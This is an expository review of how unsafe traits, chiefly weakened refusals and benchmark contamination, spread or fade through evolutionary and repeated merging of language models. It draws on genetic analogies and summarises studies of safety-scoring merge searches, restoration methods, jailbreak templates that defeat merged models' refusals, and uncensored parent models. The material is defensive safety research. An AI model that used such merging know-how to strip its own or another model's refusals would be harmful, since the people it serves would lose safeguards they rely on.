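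If accuracy really stayed the same, the unsafe trait can't have been a necessary side effect of the skill. The search had only one coefficient for each task vector, so it couldn't separate the two by layer, but it could still find a better coefficient. Two behaviours of one parent can weaken at different rates as its coefficient shrinks, so a search that scores both can look for a value that keeps most of the skill and little of the unsafe trait.

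With three parents, evolution with refusals scored 76.6 on alignment, while grid search scored 76.5 without any safety data. Adding refusals therefore only brought the evolved merge back to the level that selecting for benchmark accuracy had already reached. The merge scored 5 points above grid search on the STEM pair and 7 points above on the biology pair, so the refusals did more than undo the damage there. None of the three merges was as safe as its safest parent, and the three-parent merge fell 15 points short.

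The experiment also used the same classifier, Llama Guard, to select the refusals that the search learned to reproduce and to score the finished merges. If Llama Guard classifies some evasive or half-harmful answers as safe, the search could have selected for those answers and the merges would still have scored well. Scoring the merges with an unrelated classifier would rule this out.

Hammoud and colleagues also varied the weight given to the refusal loss, the number of generated examples and the number of search steps. They describe the method as robust in several conditions. The weight is the most relevant to linkage because it corresponds to k, the penalty for harm in the two-block example. Varying the number of steps could test whether selecting for capability spreads the unsafe trait. If it does, a capability-only search should become less safe over successive generations, while a search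 using random scores should show no such trend.

They adapted a second method, LM-Cocktail, which calculates the parents' shares in one step instead of searching for them:

λ_t = exp(−loss_t) / Σ_j exp(−loss_j)

Here loss_t is parent t's own loss on the example answers. If an expert has a loss of 1.0 on questions from its field and a chat model has 1.5, the expert gets 62% of the merge. If refusals then make up half of the examples, and the expert has a loss of 2.5 on them and the chat model 0.5, the average losses become 1.75 and 1.0, and the expert's share falls to 32%. The trade-off is that refusals can count for more only if the parent with the skill gets a smaller share.

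### A later search with random merges for comparison

In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a merge search that measured safety much more widely. They wanted to restore refusals in medical models that read both text and images. One of these, Lingshu-7B, scored only 47.5% for safety on HarmBench and was less safe than the general model it was fine-tuned from.

The researchers made two vectors. The medical vector was Lingshu's weights minus those of the general model. For the safety vector, they first trained the general model to comply with harmful requests, then subtracted the weights of this unsafe version from the original. They removed the part of the safety vector that pointed along the medical one and scaled both to the same length. CMA-ES chose how much of each to add, using

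fitness = a × medical accuracy + b × safety score

where a and b are fixed weights. They tried one coefficient per vector for the whole model and, separately, one per vector for each layer.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues also tested three sets of coefficients from the first generation, before any selection. Testing for hitchhiking requires unselected merges like these. The averages below cover all 15 of the paper's safety tests and all eight of its medical tests.

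| Lingshu-7B | HarmBench, direct requests | Average safety | Average medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original medical model | 47.5 | 53.1 | 61.6 |
| Average of three random merges | 63.1 | 86.3 | 51.0 |
| Searched, one coefficient per vector | 90.5 | 90.4 | 60.6 |
| Searched, one per layer | 100.0 | 98.0 | 59.2 |

Most of the improvement in average safety came from adding the safety vector, since even the random merges were 33 points safer than the original model. With one coefficient per vector, selection added another 4 points of safety and nearly 10 points of medical accuracy. The selected merge was slightly less safe than the random ones on five of the 15 safety tests.

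Three random merges are too few to estimate the benefit of selection precisely. Their HarmBench scores had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the apparent 27-point benefit on that test is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Some of the random merges also did so badly on medical questions that they may have been partly broken, which can make a model look safe.

Zhao and colleagues report no search that scored medical accuracy alone, but their results suggest that such a search might move towards the original Lingshu, which is unsafe. The merge formula gives back the original Lingshu when the safety coefficient is zero and the medical coefficient has the right value, so a search with one coefficient per vector could reach it. The original was slightly more accurate than the searched merge on all eight medical tests, by an average of 1 point. Its average safety was 37 points lower, but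 a search for medical accuracy alone would not penalise that.

Giving safety even 5% as much weight as medical accuracy would outweigh that incentive and favour the safer merge, because the searched merge loses about 0.03 points of medical accuracy for each point of safety it gains over the original model. Unlike in the two-block example, a single coefficient per vector is enough to avoid the harm with little loss of accuracy, because safety has its own vector.

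The difference might also be too small for a real search to detect. If the score came from a few hundred questions, chance could easily hide a 1-point advantage, and the starting point would influence the final safety coefficient more than selection would.

Controlling layers separately made Lingshu safer, with some loss of accuracy. Its score on VQA-RAD, a test with medical images, fell from 66.3 to 58.1, while its score on one medical exam rose from 62.2 to 64.2. Zhao and colleagues take the safety gain as evidence that safety is unevenly distributed across layers. Another possible explanation is that the search with more coefficients happened to settle on a different balance between safety and medical accuracy. Comparing the best safety score each kind of search can reach at each level of accuracy would distinguish these explanations.

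### Other searches that score safety

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, tested a search in which whole models move through the space of possible weights. Each model keeps a velocity, a direction in which to change all its weights, and the program updates it as

v ← (1/C) [r_v φ_v v + r_p φ_p (p − x) + r_g φ_g (g − x) − r_w φ_w (g_w − x)]

The model's current weights are x, p is the best version of that model so far, g is the best model any member of the swarm has found, and g_w is the worst. The φ terms are fixed settings, the r terms are random numbers between 0 and 1, and C is the sum of the four products of r and φ. The search then moves x a step in the direction v.

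Every step towards g changes all the weights behind g's behaviour, including behaviour that the score doesn't measure. The step away from g_w can also take a model outside the range of its parents. If a swarm were optimised only for mathematics, and its worst model at mathematics happened to be the most reliable at refusing harmful requests, this step would push the other models away from those refusals.

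Feng and colleagues scored safety directly, so they didn't test for that problem. They started with ten experts fine-tuned from Gemma-7B and ran a separate search for each benchmark, using 200 examples. On RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model produces toxic text, their swarm search reached 0.956. The best single expert scored 0.860, a plain average of the experts 0.875, and a version of Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search 0.870.

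The evolutionary search did no better than plain averaging on this test, even though it selected for low toxicity. Including a safety measure in the fitness function therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will improve it. The swarm had more freedom, since it could keep changing the models themselves instead of only choosing how to combine ten fixed ones.

Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with a fitness function that averaged eight benchmarks, including AbstainQA, which tests whether a model holds back likely errors. The base model scored 0.101 on AbstainQA. Three established searches scored lower, at 0.078, 0.071 and 0.059, while Jiang and colleagues' own method scored 0.130. A plain average of the parents scored 0.048, so all three established searches still did better than an unselected merge. Compared only with the base model, they would seem to have selected for worse behaviour.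 AbstainQA doesn't involve harmful requests, but the same error is easy to make when measuring refusals.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) also treats alignment as something to optimise. It evolves networks that decide how to combine experts trained for different objectives, and keeps a range of compromises for the user to choose from. Song and Zheng consider it essential to score a merge on several objectives when it has to balance safety with reasoning.

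These searches test whether selection can improve safety when the score includes it, so they don't show what happens to safety when the score ignores it. Kozodoi and colleagues' greedy soup comes close to testing that case, but it is a much simpler search that can only include or exclude a parent.

Outside merging, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tracked refusal rates as three models trained themselves for capability alone. The rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. This method, called self-evolution, changes the weights by gradient training, so the drop in refusals isn't inherited from a parent model.

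### What a fixed list of harmful prompts can miss

Hammoud and colleagues scored alignment by asking each harmful question once, in plain words. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that such scores don't predict how a merged model responds to someone trying to get around its refusals.

The researchers merged a mathematics skill into several chat models without any search. Merges based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B looked safe on plain requests. The researchers then put each request into six public jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings designed to defeat refusals, and counted the attack as successful if any template worked. It succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests with the Qwen merges and on 22% to 24% with the Llama merges. The merges inherited much of this weakness from the chat models, and the plain requests did not reveal it.

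This matters most for the searches that scored refusals. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to shallow safety training, which mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The reference answers in Hammoud and colleagues' safety data are typically short refusals, such as an apology, so their search rewarded merges for producing the right opening words. The resulting score of 96.0 on the biology pair could overstate how well that merge would resist a determined user.

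The choice of judge can also shift the results. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and used them to check two classifiers. Chance-corrected agreement with the hand labels was 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3, which flagged too many answers as unsafe and gave estimates of successful attacks that were 10 to 40 points higher. Hammoud and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard, which may behave differently. A judge that was equally strict with every model would lower all the scores in their table without changing the ranking, but one that is affected by style could penalise some merges more than others. The 27-point gap with three parents is large enough to be worth checking by hand.

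## Ways to remove the unsafe trait, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to test every parent model for safety and discard those that fail, but this also loses whatever those parents did well. Most other remedies keep the unsafe parent and change the merge, by giving that parent a smaller share, restoring some of its layers, or adding weight changes that bring back refusals.

### What safety screening discards

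Discarding unsafe parents is the counterpart of background selection, in which harmless or useful variants disappear because they sit beside harmful ones. The formula for the share of chromosomes free of harmful mutations also works for parent models. If parents fail u safety tests on average, and the failures are independent, then

share of parents that pass every test = e^(−u)

78% of the parents remain when u = 0.25, but only 8% remain when u = 2.5. Every added test raises u, so a thorough screen could leave few parents to merge. The formula probably overstates the loss, because a parent with weak refusals tends to fail many tests at once.

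Even a single safety test can mean giving up the gains from fine-tuning. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on school mathematics, biomedical questions and three telecom tasks. All 20 resulting experts answered more harmful prompts than the models they started from, so a rule against experts less safe than their starting model would have rejected every one. For Qwen2.5-7B, returning to the starting model would have lowered the mathematics score from 77.0 to 54.6.

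Screening candidates during a search has a similar drawback. If a search makes nine merges per generation and a safety threshold rejects six, only three are left to guide the search.

In simulations of background selection, recombination quickly reduced the loss of useful variants by separating them from nearby harmful ones. If the analogy to model merging holds, remedies that treat a parent model as a single unit should remove much of its skill, and remedies that treat its layers separately should remove less.

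### Linkage drag and backcrossing

Plant breeders have long had to separate useful genes from harmful ones nearby. A wild rice plant may have a gene for disease resistance and many others that lower yield. The breeder crosses it with a good commercial variety, keeps the offspring that inherit the resistance, and crosses those with the commercial variety again. *Optimized breeding strategies for multiple trait integration* explains that each of these repeat crosses, called backcrosses, halves what remains of the wild plant's genome on average.

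The region around the resistance gene shrinks more slowly. If the recombination rate between an unwanted gene and the resistance gene is r, the unwanted gene remains after t backcrosses with probability (1 − r)^t. After ten backcrosses, this probability is 0.1% for a gene on another chromosome (r = 0.5) but 90% for a close neighbour (r = 0.01). Breeders call the harm from these leftover neighbours linkage drag.

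To reduce the unwanted DNA inherited with a useful gene, breeders look for plants in which recombination happened close to that gene. *Marker-assisted backcrossing* describes how they find these plants without waiting to see how they grow, using markers, which are known DNA differences on either side of the gene. Recombination close to the gene on both sides at once is extremely rare, so the process usually takes at least two generations. It can also take many plants. *Updating the Genome of the Elite Rice Variety Kongyu131* reports screening 960 seedlings for recombination on one side of the desired segment.

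More recombination greatly reduces drag. *Enhancing backcross programs through increased recombination* simulated a useful gene in a region where recombination is rare. After two backcrosses, the donor segment around it averaged 5.4 million DNA letters in normal plants and 0.49 million in plants with strongly increased recombination. Drag also varies from gene to gene. *Pseudo-backcrossing design for rapidly pyramiding multiple traits into a preferential rice variety* compared selection for five single genes and found large, persistent drag with only one, a disease-resistance gene called Xa21.

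Backcrossing has a drawback similar to screening's. According to *Benefit of Introgression Depends on Level of Genetic Trait Variation*, it also makes useful new variants elsewhere in the donor's genome less likely to enter the breeding stock.

### Merging back towards the aligned model

The counterpart in merging is to mix an expert with the aligned model it was fine-tuned from:

θ_merge = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_expert

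Each merge at λ = 0.5 halves the expert's whole task vector, so three in a row leave an eighth of it and give exactly the same model as one merge at λ = 0.125. Repeated backcrossing is more selective, because the breeder keeps the useful gene intact in every generation while the rest of the donor's genome halves. Repeated merging can help only if the unsafe trait fades faster than the skill.

In Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, it often did. They fine-tuned three aligned models on four harmless tasks, merged each expert with its starting model, and chose λ from nine values by the task score alone. These are some of the results, with the share of harmful prompts answered on HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful requests:

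| Model and task | Task score: aligned / expert / merge | Harmful prompts answered: aligned / expert / merge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 1.2% / 12.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, medical advice | 0.524 / 0.571 / 0.574 | 1.2% / 38.9% / 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 1.2% / 11.7% / 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 9.1% / 17.9% / 12.3% |
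| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 0.936 / 0.937 / 0.949 | 9.1% / 8.1% / 9.4% |

The merge scored higher than the expert on the task in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task, and answered fewer harmful prompts in ten. The three drops in task score were 0.003 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. So the merge chosen for its skill was usually safer than the expert, apparently because fine-tuning had gone past the point where it helped most. These results don't measure the effect of selection, because they compare the chosen merge with the expert rather than with the average of the nine merges.

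The medical results also show how selection could go wrong. Farn and colleagues repeated the procedure with SLERP. The merge it selected for Llama-3 had a task score of 0.579, compared with 0.574 for the linear merge, but answered 24.3% of the harmful prompts instead of 4.1%. SLERP and linear merging give nearly the same model at the same λ, so the two procedures probably settled on different values. If so, the change in λ that slightly raised the task score also made the model answer about six times as many harmful prompts.

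These merges don't show how close together the skill and the harm are in the weights, because a single coefficient scales both. The choice of ancestor also matters. Gemma lost 28 points on a safety test when 10% of it came from its base model, because the base model had no safety training.

### Restoring only the layers that deviate

SafeMERGE is closer to a breeder's use of markers, because it decides separately for each block of weights whether to intervene. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned two weight matrices in each layer with LoRA. For each matrix they first computed what alignment training had changed:

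V = W_aligned − W_base

They then compared the expert's weight change ΔW with a version of it that keeps mainly the part along those directions:

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

If fine-tuning moved the matrix mostly along the directions that alignment had used, ρ is close to 1. If it moved the matrix mostly in other directions, ρ is low. Wherever ρ falls below a threshold of about 0.7, SafeMERGE mixes in a second adapter, which the researchers trained on harmful questions with safe answers:

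ΔW_merge = α ΔW_expert + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

In the mathematics expert based on Llama-3.1-8B, this affected 29 of 64 matrices, with α at 0.8.

Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with several other methods. The table gives averages over four models and two tasks, mathematics and biomedical questions. A classifier judged the answers to harmful prompts from a list called DirectHarm.

| Method | Task score | Harmful prompts answered |
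|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before fine-tuning | 60.7 | 12.2% |
| Expert | 70.3 | 23.2% |
| RESTA: subtract the task vector of a deliberately unsafe model | 62.4 | 13.4% |
| Merge the whole expert with the aligned model | 67.0 | 14.1% |
| SafeLoRA: in matrices with low ρ, keep only the part along the alignment directions | 71.0 | 16.4% |
| SafeInstruct: add safety examples to the fine-tuning data | 70.3 | 12.0% |
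| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9% |

The two methods that change the whole model lost 3.3 and 7.9 of the 9.6 points gained from fine-tuning, while the two that pick out individual matrices lost none on average. This pattern fits the prediction from background selection.

The large loss from RESTA has a different cause. RESTA leaves the expert's own task vector at full strength and subtracts another model's, so subtracting that vector must itself have reduced the skill. This fits the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the same main directions of weight change strengthen both harmful behaviour and mathematical ability.

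The loss from merging the whole expert is harder to interpret, because Farn and colleagues, who proposed that method, found almost no loss. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps merged the models differently. Djuhera and colleagues write the merge as the expert's weights plus half of the aligned model's weights, which is a sum rather than an average.

SafeMERGE isn't the best evidence about linkage either, although it has the best results in the table. It left the Llama-3.1 expert's weight changes at about 91% of their original strength on average, which is probably too small a reduction to explain the fall in harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8%. Most of the improvement would then have come from the safe adapter, which would also explain why the merge was safer than the original aligned model.

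SafeLoRA only removes part of the expert's changes, without adding any safety training. It undid about 60% of the increase in harmful answers without lowering average skill. This suggests that much of the safety damage from fine-tuning on harmless data is only loosely linked to the skill, so a merge with separate coefficients for each matrix could leave that damage out.

Ponkshe and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they filtered a model trained on mathematics mixed with harmful answers. Removing the main alignment directions lowered its mathematics score faster than removing random directions did, but made it safer at about the same rate. The results may differ because they filtered every matrix, while SafeLoRA changes only some, but the training data may matter more. Restoring refusals that a model lost by accident could do less damage to its other skills than removing harmful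 behaviour it learned from examples.

When Djuhera and colleagues chose matrices by how far they had moved instead of by direction, the Llama-3.1 merge scored 42.1 in mathematics, below even the 73.8 of the model before fine-tuning. Since a bad choice of matrices can break the model, the cosine criterion needs a better control. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen matrices would show how much of SafeMERGE's success is due to ρ. The researchers also tuned their settings on the test questions, as is usual with these safety tests, although a check on Llama-3.1 with separate data gave about the same threshold.

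### Adding refusals from another model

Other methods leave the expert alone and add a safe trait to it. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced MergeAlign, which adds two full task vectors to a base model:

θ_merge = θ_base + τ_expert + τ_aligned

The expert models were versions of Llama-3-8B for medicine and finance, and the aligned parent was Meta's chat version of the same base model. The safety columns show the share of harmful prompts that got a safe answer.

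| Model | Average task score | BeaverTails safety | Red-team safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 medicine, 68.9 finance | 70.9% | 22.6% |
| Aligned parent | 58.1 medicine, 70.8 finance | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Medical expert | 61.4 | 67.8% | 29.7% |
| Medical merge | 61.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Finance expert | 74.5 | 79.7% | 53.0% |
| Finance merge | 74.1 | 99.7% | 97.9% |

MergeAlign's merged models were about as safe as the aligned parent and almost as skilled as the experts. But the base model was already unsafe, and both experts were safer than it was on the red-team prompts. The experts lacked safety training, so MergeAlign added missing safety rather than separating a harmful trait from a skill. The small loss of skill makes the method useful for experts that lack safety training, but it is little evidence of how tightly unsafe traits and skills are linked.

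Some losses also don't show up in the averages. Making the finance merge safer lowered its score on questions about financial reports from 74.4 to 67.6, but raised its score on a test of sentiment in financial news by 8.8 points.

MergeAlign also worked on a Qwen2.5 coding model, with little effect on its coding ability. On the mathematics model, it reduced both safety and mathematical skill. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Since both traits got worse, interference between the parents is a more likely explanation than linkage.

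In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train the added vector to interfere less. They fine-tune a model a little further on harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it gradually less safe. Then they hold that model fixed, train a small patch to restore refusals without changing its answers to ordinary requests, and repeat both steps. The finished patch works on any expert fine-tuned from the same model, without further adjustment.

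The patch was tested on experts trained on a useful task mixed with harmful examples, which resemble a skilled parent with an unsafe trait. A mathematics expert based on Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 12% of harmful prompts before the patch and 100% after it, while its accuracy stayed at 40%. For a mathematics expert based on Qwen3.5-9B, the share of safe answers rose from 1% to 100% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, the largest loss in the six mixtures tested. RESTA raised safety no higher than 50% in any of the six.

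This is strong evidence that the two behaviours can be separated, even in a parent that learned the harm from examples, but it doesn't show that they have separate causes. The patched model still contains the weight changes that cause the harm, along with a second set that suppresses their effect. Similarly, a suppressor mutation in genetics hides the effect of another mutation without removing it. If a later merge included the expert but not the patch, the harm could return.

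Further training is an alternative to merging and can require very little data. Guo and colleagues used 50 safety examples to restore refusals that fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples had weakened. In one Llama model, scores on three general tests rose by 1 to 4 points. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that realignment often slightly reduces usefulness. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, was the strongest method it tested in most cases, but it also reduced usefulness.

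### Constraining self-training

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, by Liu and colleagues, uses "evolution" to mean a single model training on its own answers, rather than evolutionary merging. In one of its two procedures, the model writes several answers to each problem, scores them against each other and adjusts its weights towards the better ones. In the other, it also invents the problems. Neither procedure involves a population of models or recombination, so these models don't lose their refusals through hitchhiking.

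The remedy could still be useful for merging. Liu and colleagues first re-described the model's internal activity as a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They scored each feature f by its contribution to a refusal:

score = f × ∂ log p(refusal) / ∂f

The features with high scores on harmful prompts form what they call the safety circuit, which was 1.2% to 1.8% of the total. Turning it off in a small Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing equally many random features had no consistent effect. During self-training, they then penalised any change in the circuit's activity:

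objective = capability reward − λ × (distance of the circuit's activity from its original state)

| Model and length of training | Method | Refuses harmful requests | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | No constraint | 69.9% | 64.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | Anchored circuit | 98.5% | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | No constraint | 61.2% | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | Anchored circuit | 95.8% | 45.4 |

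Improving safety barely lowered the capability scores, but those scores don't measure needless refusals. Needless refusals rose sharply as λ increased, and for the recommended setting Liu and colleagues report only that the model refused fewer than 18% of innocent requests. Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. It gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and it reports exactly the same unconstrained safety score, 69.85%, for two different models. The overall pattern appears in three model families, so it is more reliable than any single number.

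*SafeSeek* (2026) found that protecting a circuit also worked in ordinary fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B to be more helpful reduced its safe answers from 94.5% to 89.8%, but only to 93.8% when the circuit was protected. The protected model also scored 1 point higher in mathematics than the unprotected one. These results are more encouraging than those of earlier attempts, which froze the weights behind Llama-2's refusals but didn't stop the model from losing the refusals. This may be partly because a circuit's activity also depends on weights outside it, so anchoring that activity can catch changes that freezing misses.

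A merge search could use the same penalty in its fitness function by measuring how far each candidate's circuit has moved from an aligned parent's. Hammoud and colleagues instead added example refusals to their search to score safety. The penalty would help only if the search could reach a merge with both the skill and an intact circuit.

### What a safety score leaves in place

All these remedies target the harm that researchers chose to measure, which was nearly always compliance with plainly worded harmful requests. Unsafe traits outside that measure can spread as easily as before. Neither Djuhera and colleagues nor Farn and colleagues tested jailbreaks, and Farn and colleagues found that some categories of harm within a single list of requests didn't improve after merging. An anchored refusal circuit also gives no direct protection against a model that answers an innocent medical question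 with dangerous advice.

Selecting for safety can make another trait worse. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Mistral-7B for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and combinations of these, then merged them by 13 methods. They measured harmlessness as the average of two tests, one on harmful requests and one on refusals, and honesty by how well a model avoids making things up. The merge with the highest harmlessness score, 83.1, had the lowest honesty score, 56.1. Choosing a merge by harmlessness alone would therefore have meant an honesty score about 4 points below the average of 60.2.

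Llama-3-8B gave the opposite result. Its most harmless merge scored 58.2 for honesty, 2 points above the average. Each result depends on a single winning merge, so either could be due to chance. The harmlessness scores alone did not indicate that the results would differ.

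## What happens when merges are merged again

A merged model can become a parent in another merge, and some public models come from more than a dozen rounds of merging. Over several generations, an unsafe trait that nobody measures can fade out, settle at a low level or spread to every available parent. The outcome depends largely on which other models are merged in at each generation.

### A six-generation experiment

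Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through six generations. In each generation, every lineage trained on one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. A child started from its parent's LoRA adapter, so it inherited what the parent had learned. It then trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones, which kept it from forgetting them. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so partners could add new skills in the early generations but not in the last.

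Different groups followed different merging rules. When two models merged, the program tried giving each of them 30%, 50% or 70% of the mix and kept whichever version scored best on validation questions. These are the final accuracies over all six skills, averaged over three training runs:

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
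| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Never merge | 0.796 |

Merging helped only at first. Lineages for which merging was optional started ahead of those that never merged (0.68 versus 0.60), but by the sixth generation they no longer merged at all.

Lineages that had to merge with each other kept pace for three generations and then collapsed. The collapse still began in generation 4 when Gilestro moved two skills with conflicting conventions, one requiring answers of "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2", to the last two generations. This suggests that the conflict didn't cause the collapse. The cause may be how long the adapters have trained or how many skills they hold, but the experiment can't separate the two because both increase with every generation.

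Gilestro scored only skills and reports no safety test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an unsafe trait. The option to decline a merge would block such a trait only if the merge also lowered the skill score. Lineages accepted 56% of proposed merges in the first generation, when partners had the most to offer, and an unsafe trait could have come in with a new skill. Declining later merges with safer partners would then have kept the trait in place.

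In another version, Gilestro replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after each generation, much like a selective sweep. A trait found only in the top lineage would be in two of the three lineages after one replacement, whether or not it had improved that lineage's score.

The lineages could also have become less safe without merging, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The 150 repeated examples covered earlier skills but not refusals. In a separate simulation, Gilestro found that real examples aimed at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare knowledge, while the same number spread over ten topics preserved only 7%. By analogy, a lineage would probably need examples of refusals to keep refusing. If all three lineages lost their refusals separately, merging couldn't bring the refusals back.

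### How an unscored trait fades or persists

Suppose a trait's strength is proportional to the weight changes behind it. If parent A gets a share c of the merge, then

x_child = c · x_A + (1 − c) · x_B

where x is the strength of the trait in each model. This is blending inheritance, and the table shows what it implies for a lineage that starts with the trait at full strength. The shares are equal except in the third column.

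| Number of merges | Partners lack the trait | Partners lack it, but the carrier gets 70% | Partners have it too | Partner is the lineage's ancestor from three generations back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Many | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The third column most resembles hitchhiking. If a search gives the carrier 70% of every merge because of its skill, the trait is almost three times as strong after three merges as it would be with equal shares. Selection slows the trait's dilution but doesn't make the trait stronger than it was in the original carrier.

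Merging with an ancestor weakens the trait for two generations, because the ancestors used date from before the trait appeared. In the third merge, the ancestor is the model that first carried the trait, so the trait comes back. It eventually settles at half strength. Diluting it completely would require merging with the same early ancestor every time, which would also dilute every skill the lineage had learned since.

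Repeated merging can also spread a trait while diluting it. If three lineages are repeatedly merged with one another in equal shares and one of them starts with the trait, all three end up with about a third of it. The trait might no longer affect their answers, since broad misalignment nearly disappeared at half strength when Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one. But averaging the lineages again would leave the trait at a third. If a search then used coefficients that added up to 2, as Akiba and colleagues' search nearly did, the trait would rise to two thirds of its original strength and might become visible again.

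Once every available parent has a trait at full strength, averaging them cannot remove it. This resembles Muller's ratchet, an irreversible loss that geneticists describe in populations that never recombine. Removing the trait would require adding a safe model from outside the pool, such as the original aligned model, or identifying the changes behind the trait and subtracting them.

These percentages describe a model's weights, and its answers can change more abruptly than its weights do. The percentages also depend on the parents not interfering with each other, and the collapse in Gilestro's experiment makes that doubtful over many generations.

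### Public lineages become inbred

People who merge public models often choose partners that are already close relatives. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, measured this relatedness by comparing the parents' task vectors:

kinship = sim(τ₁, τ₂)

Here sim measures similarity, usually as the correlation between the two lists of weight changes. A kinship near 0 means the changes are unrelated, and a kinship of 1 means they follow the same pattern. For more than two parents, the researchers averaged kinship over all pairs.

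Two lines of descent, one of 14 merges and the other of 12, lead to the same high-scoring model with 7 billion parameters, YamshadowExperiment28-7B. In the shorter line, the first two parents had a kinship of 0.02, and their merge scored 2.9 points above their average. The last two had a kinship of 0.98, and the gain was only 0.25 points. In the longer line, three models each served as a parent twice.

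At a kinship of 0.98, merging hardly dilutes anything. Two task vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differ by only about a fifth of that length, so most of what is in one parent is also in the other. An unsafe trait could still depend on the part that differs, but more likely both parents have it or neither does.

Across a wider sample of public merges, the correlation between kinship and gain was −0.50, just short of statistical significance, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that kinship causes the gains to shrink. They also compared two merging strategies in a controlled test. Merging only the best-scoring models stalled at an average score of 68.7, while also trying the best model's least related partner raised the average to 69.1. The improvement is small, but it gives people a reason to look for unrelated partners, which could dilute an existing unsafe trait or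 introduce a new one.

### A hidden flaw that spread through public merges

Public merges have already spread one hidden flaw widely. Some models had trained on questions from the tests used to rank them, which is known as contamination. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, participants traced suspected contamination from a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3 through several rounds of merging. One participant looked through the best-scoring 7-billion-parameter models and concluded that most were merges of contaminated models. Marcoroni-7B-v3 had disappeared from the site by then, but its descendants were still on the leaderboard.

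The user MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed further merges built on Turdus, whose author had acknowledged that it was contaminated. Hu and colleagues traced two lines, and both include Turdus and Marcoroni-7B-v3 as parents. If every merge used equal shares, Turdus would contribute only 1/128 of the final model through the shorter line. Much more of the contamination could still persist if the other parent models had trained on the same test questions.

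Automation can speed up this kind of spread. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes a program that picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them. If 16 of those 20 had a hidden trait, at least one parent would have it in 97% of the merges, and both parents would have it in 63%.

However, contamination raised the scores people used to choose parents, so selection favoured it directly rather than through hitchhiking. It may also have inflated the scores in the kinship study, which used some of the tests that forum users had identified as contaminated. The episode shows that a flaw can pass through several generations of merges before the people making them notice, and that deleting the original model doesn't remove the flaw from its descendants.

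### Models with refusals removed as parents

Using "uncensored" models as parents is a more direct safety concern. Their makers remove refusals by further training or by editing the weights. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 of these models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

Several hundred public merges appear to involve uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing refusals, published between January 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies and 547 (4.4%) were merges.

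These counts could be too high or too low. 10a Labs had a language model sort the repositories and didn't check its accuracy against human labels. The search relied heavily on keywords, so it could have missed merges that had an uncensored parent but an ordinary name. The counts also don't give the share of all public merges that have an uncensored parent, which is needed to judge how often someone might pick up the trait by accident.

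The supply of possible parents is growing quickly. In late 2025, a program called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. The number of new uncensored models per month rose from about 89 before its release to about 338 afterwards.

In many of these merges, people probably chose the parent because it doesn't refuse requests. 10a Labs describe merging as a way to give uncensored models better abilities, such as reasoning. In that case the person is selecting for the unsafe trait, so it isn't hitchhiking. The trait could hitchhike if someone chose an uncensored model only because it wrote good stories, or if an automated search kept the model for its benchmark score.

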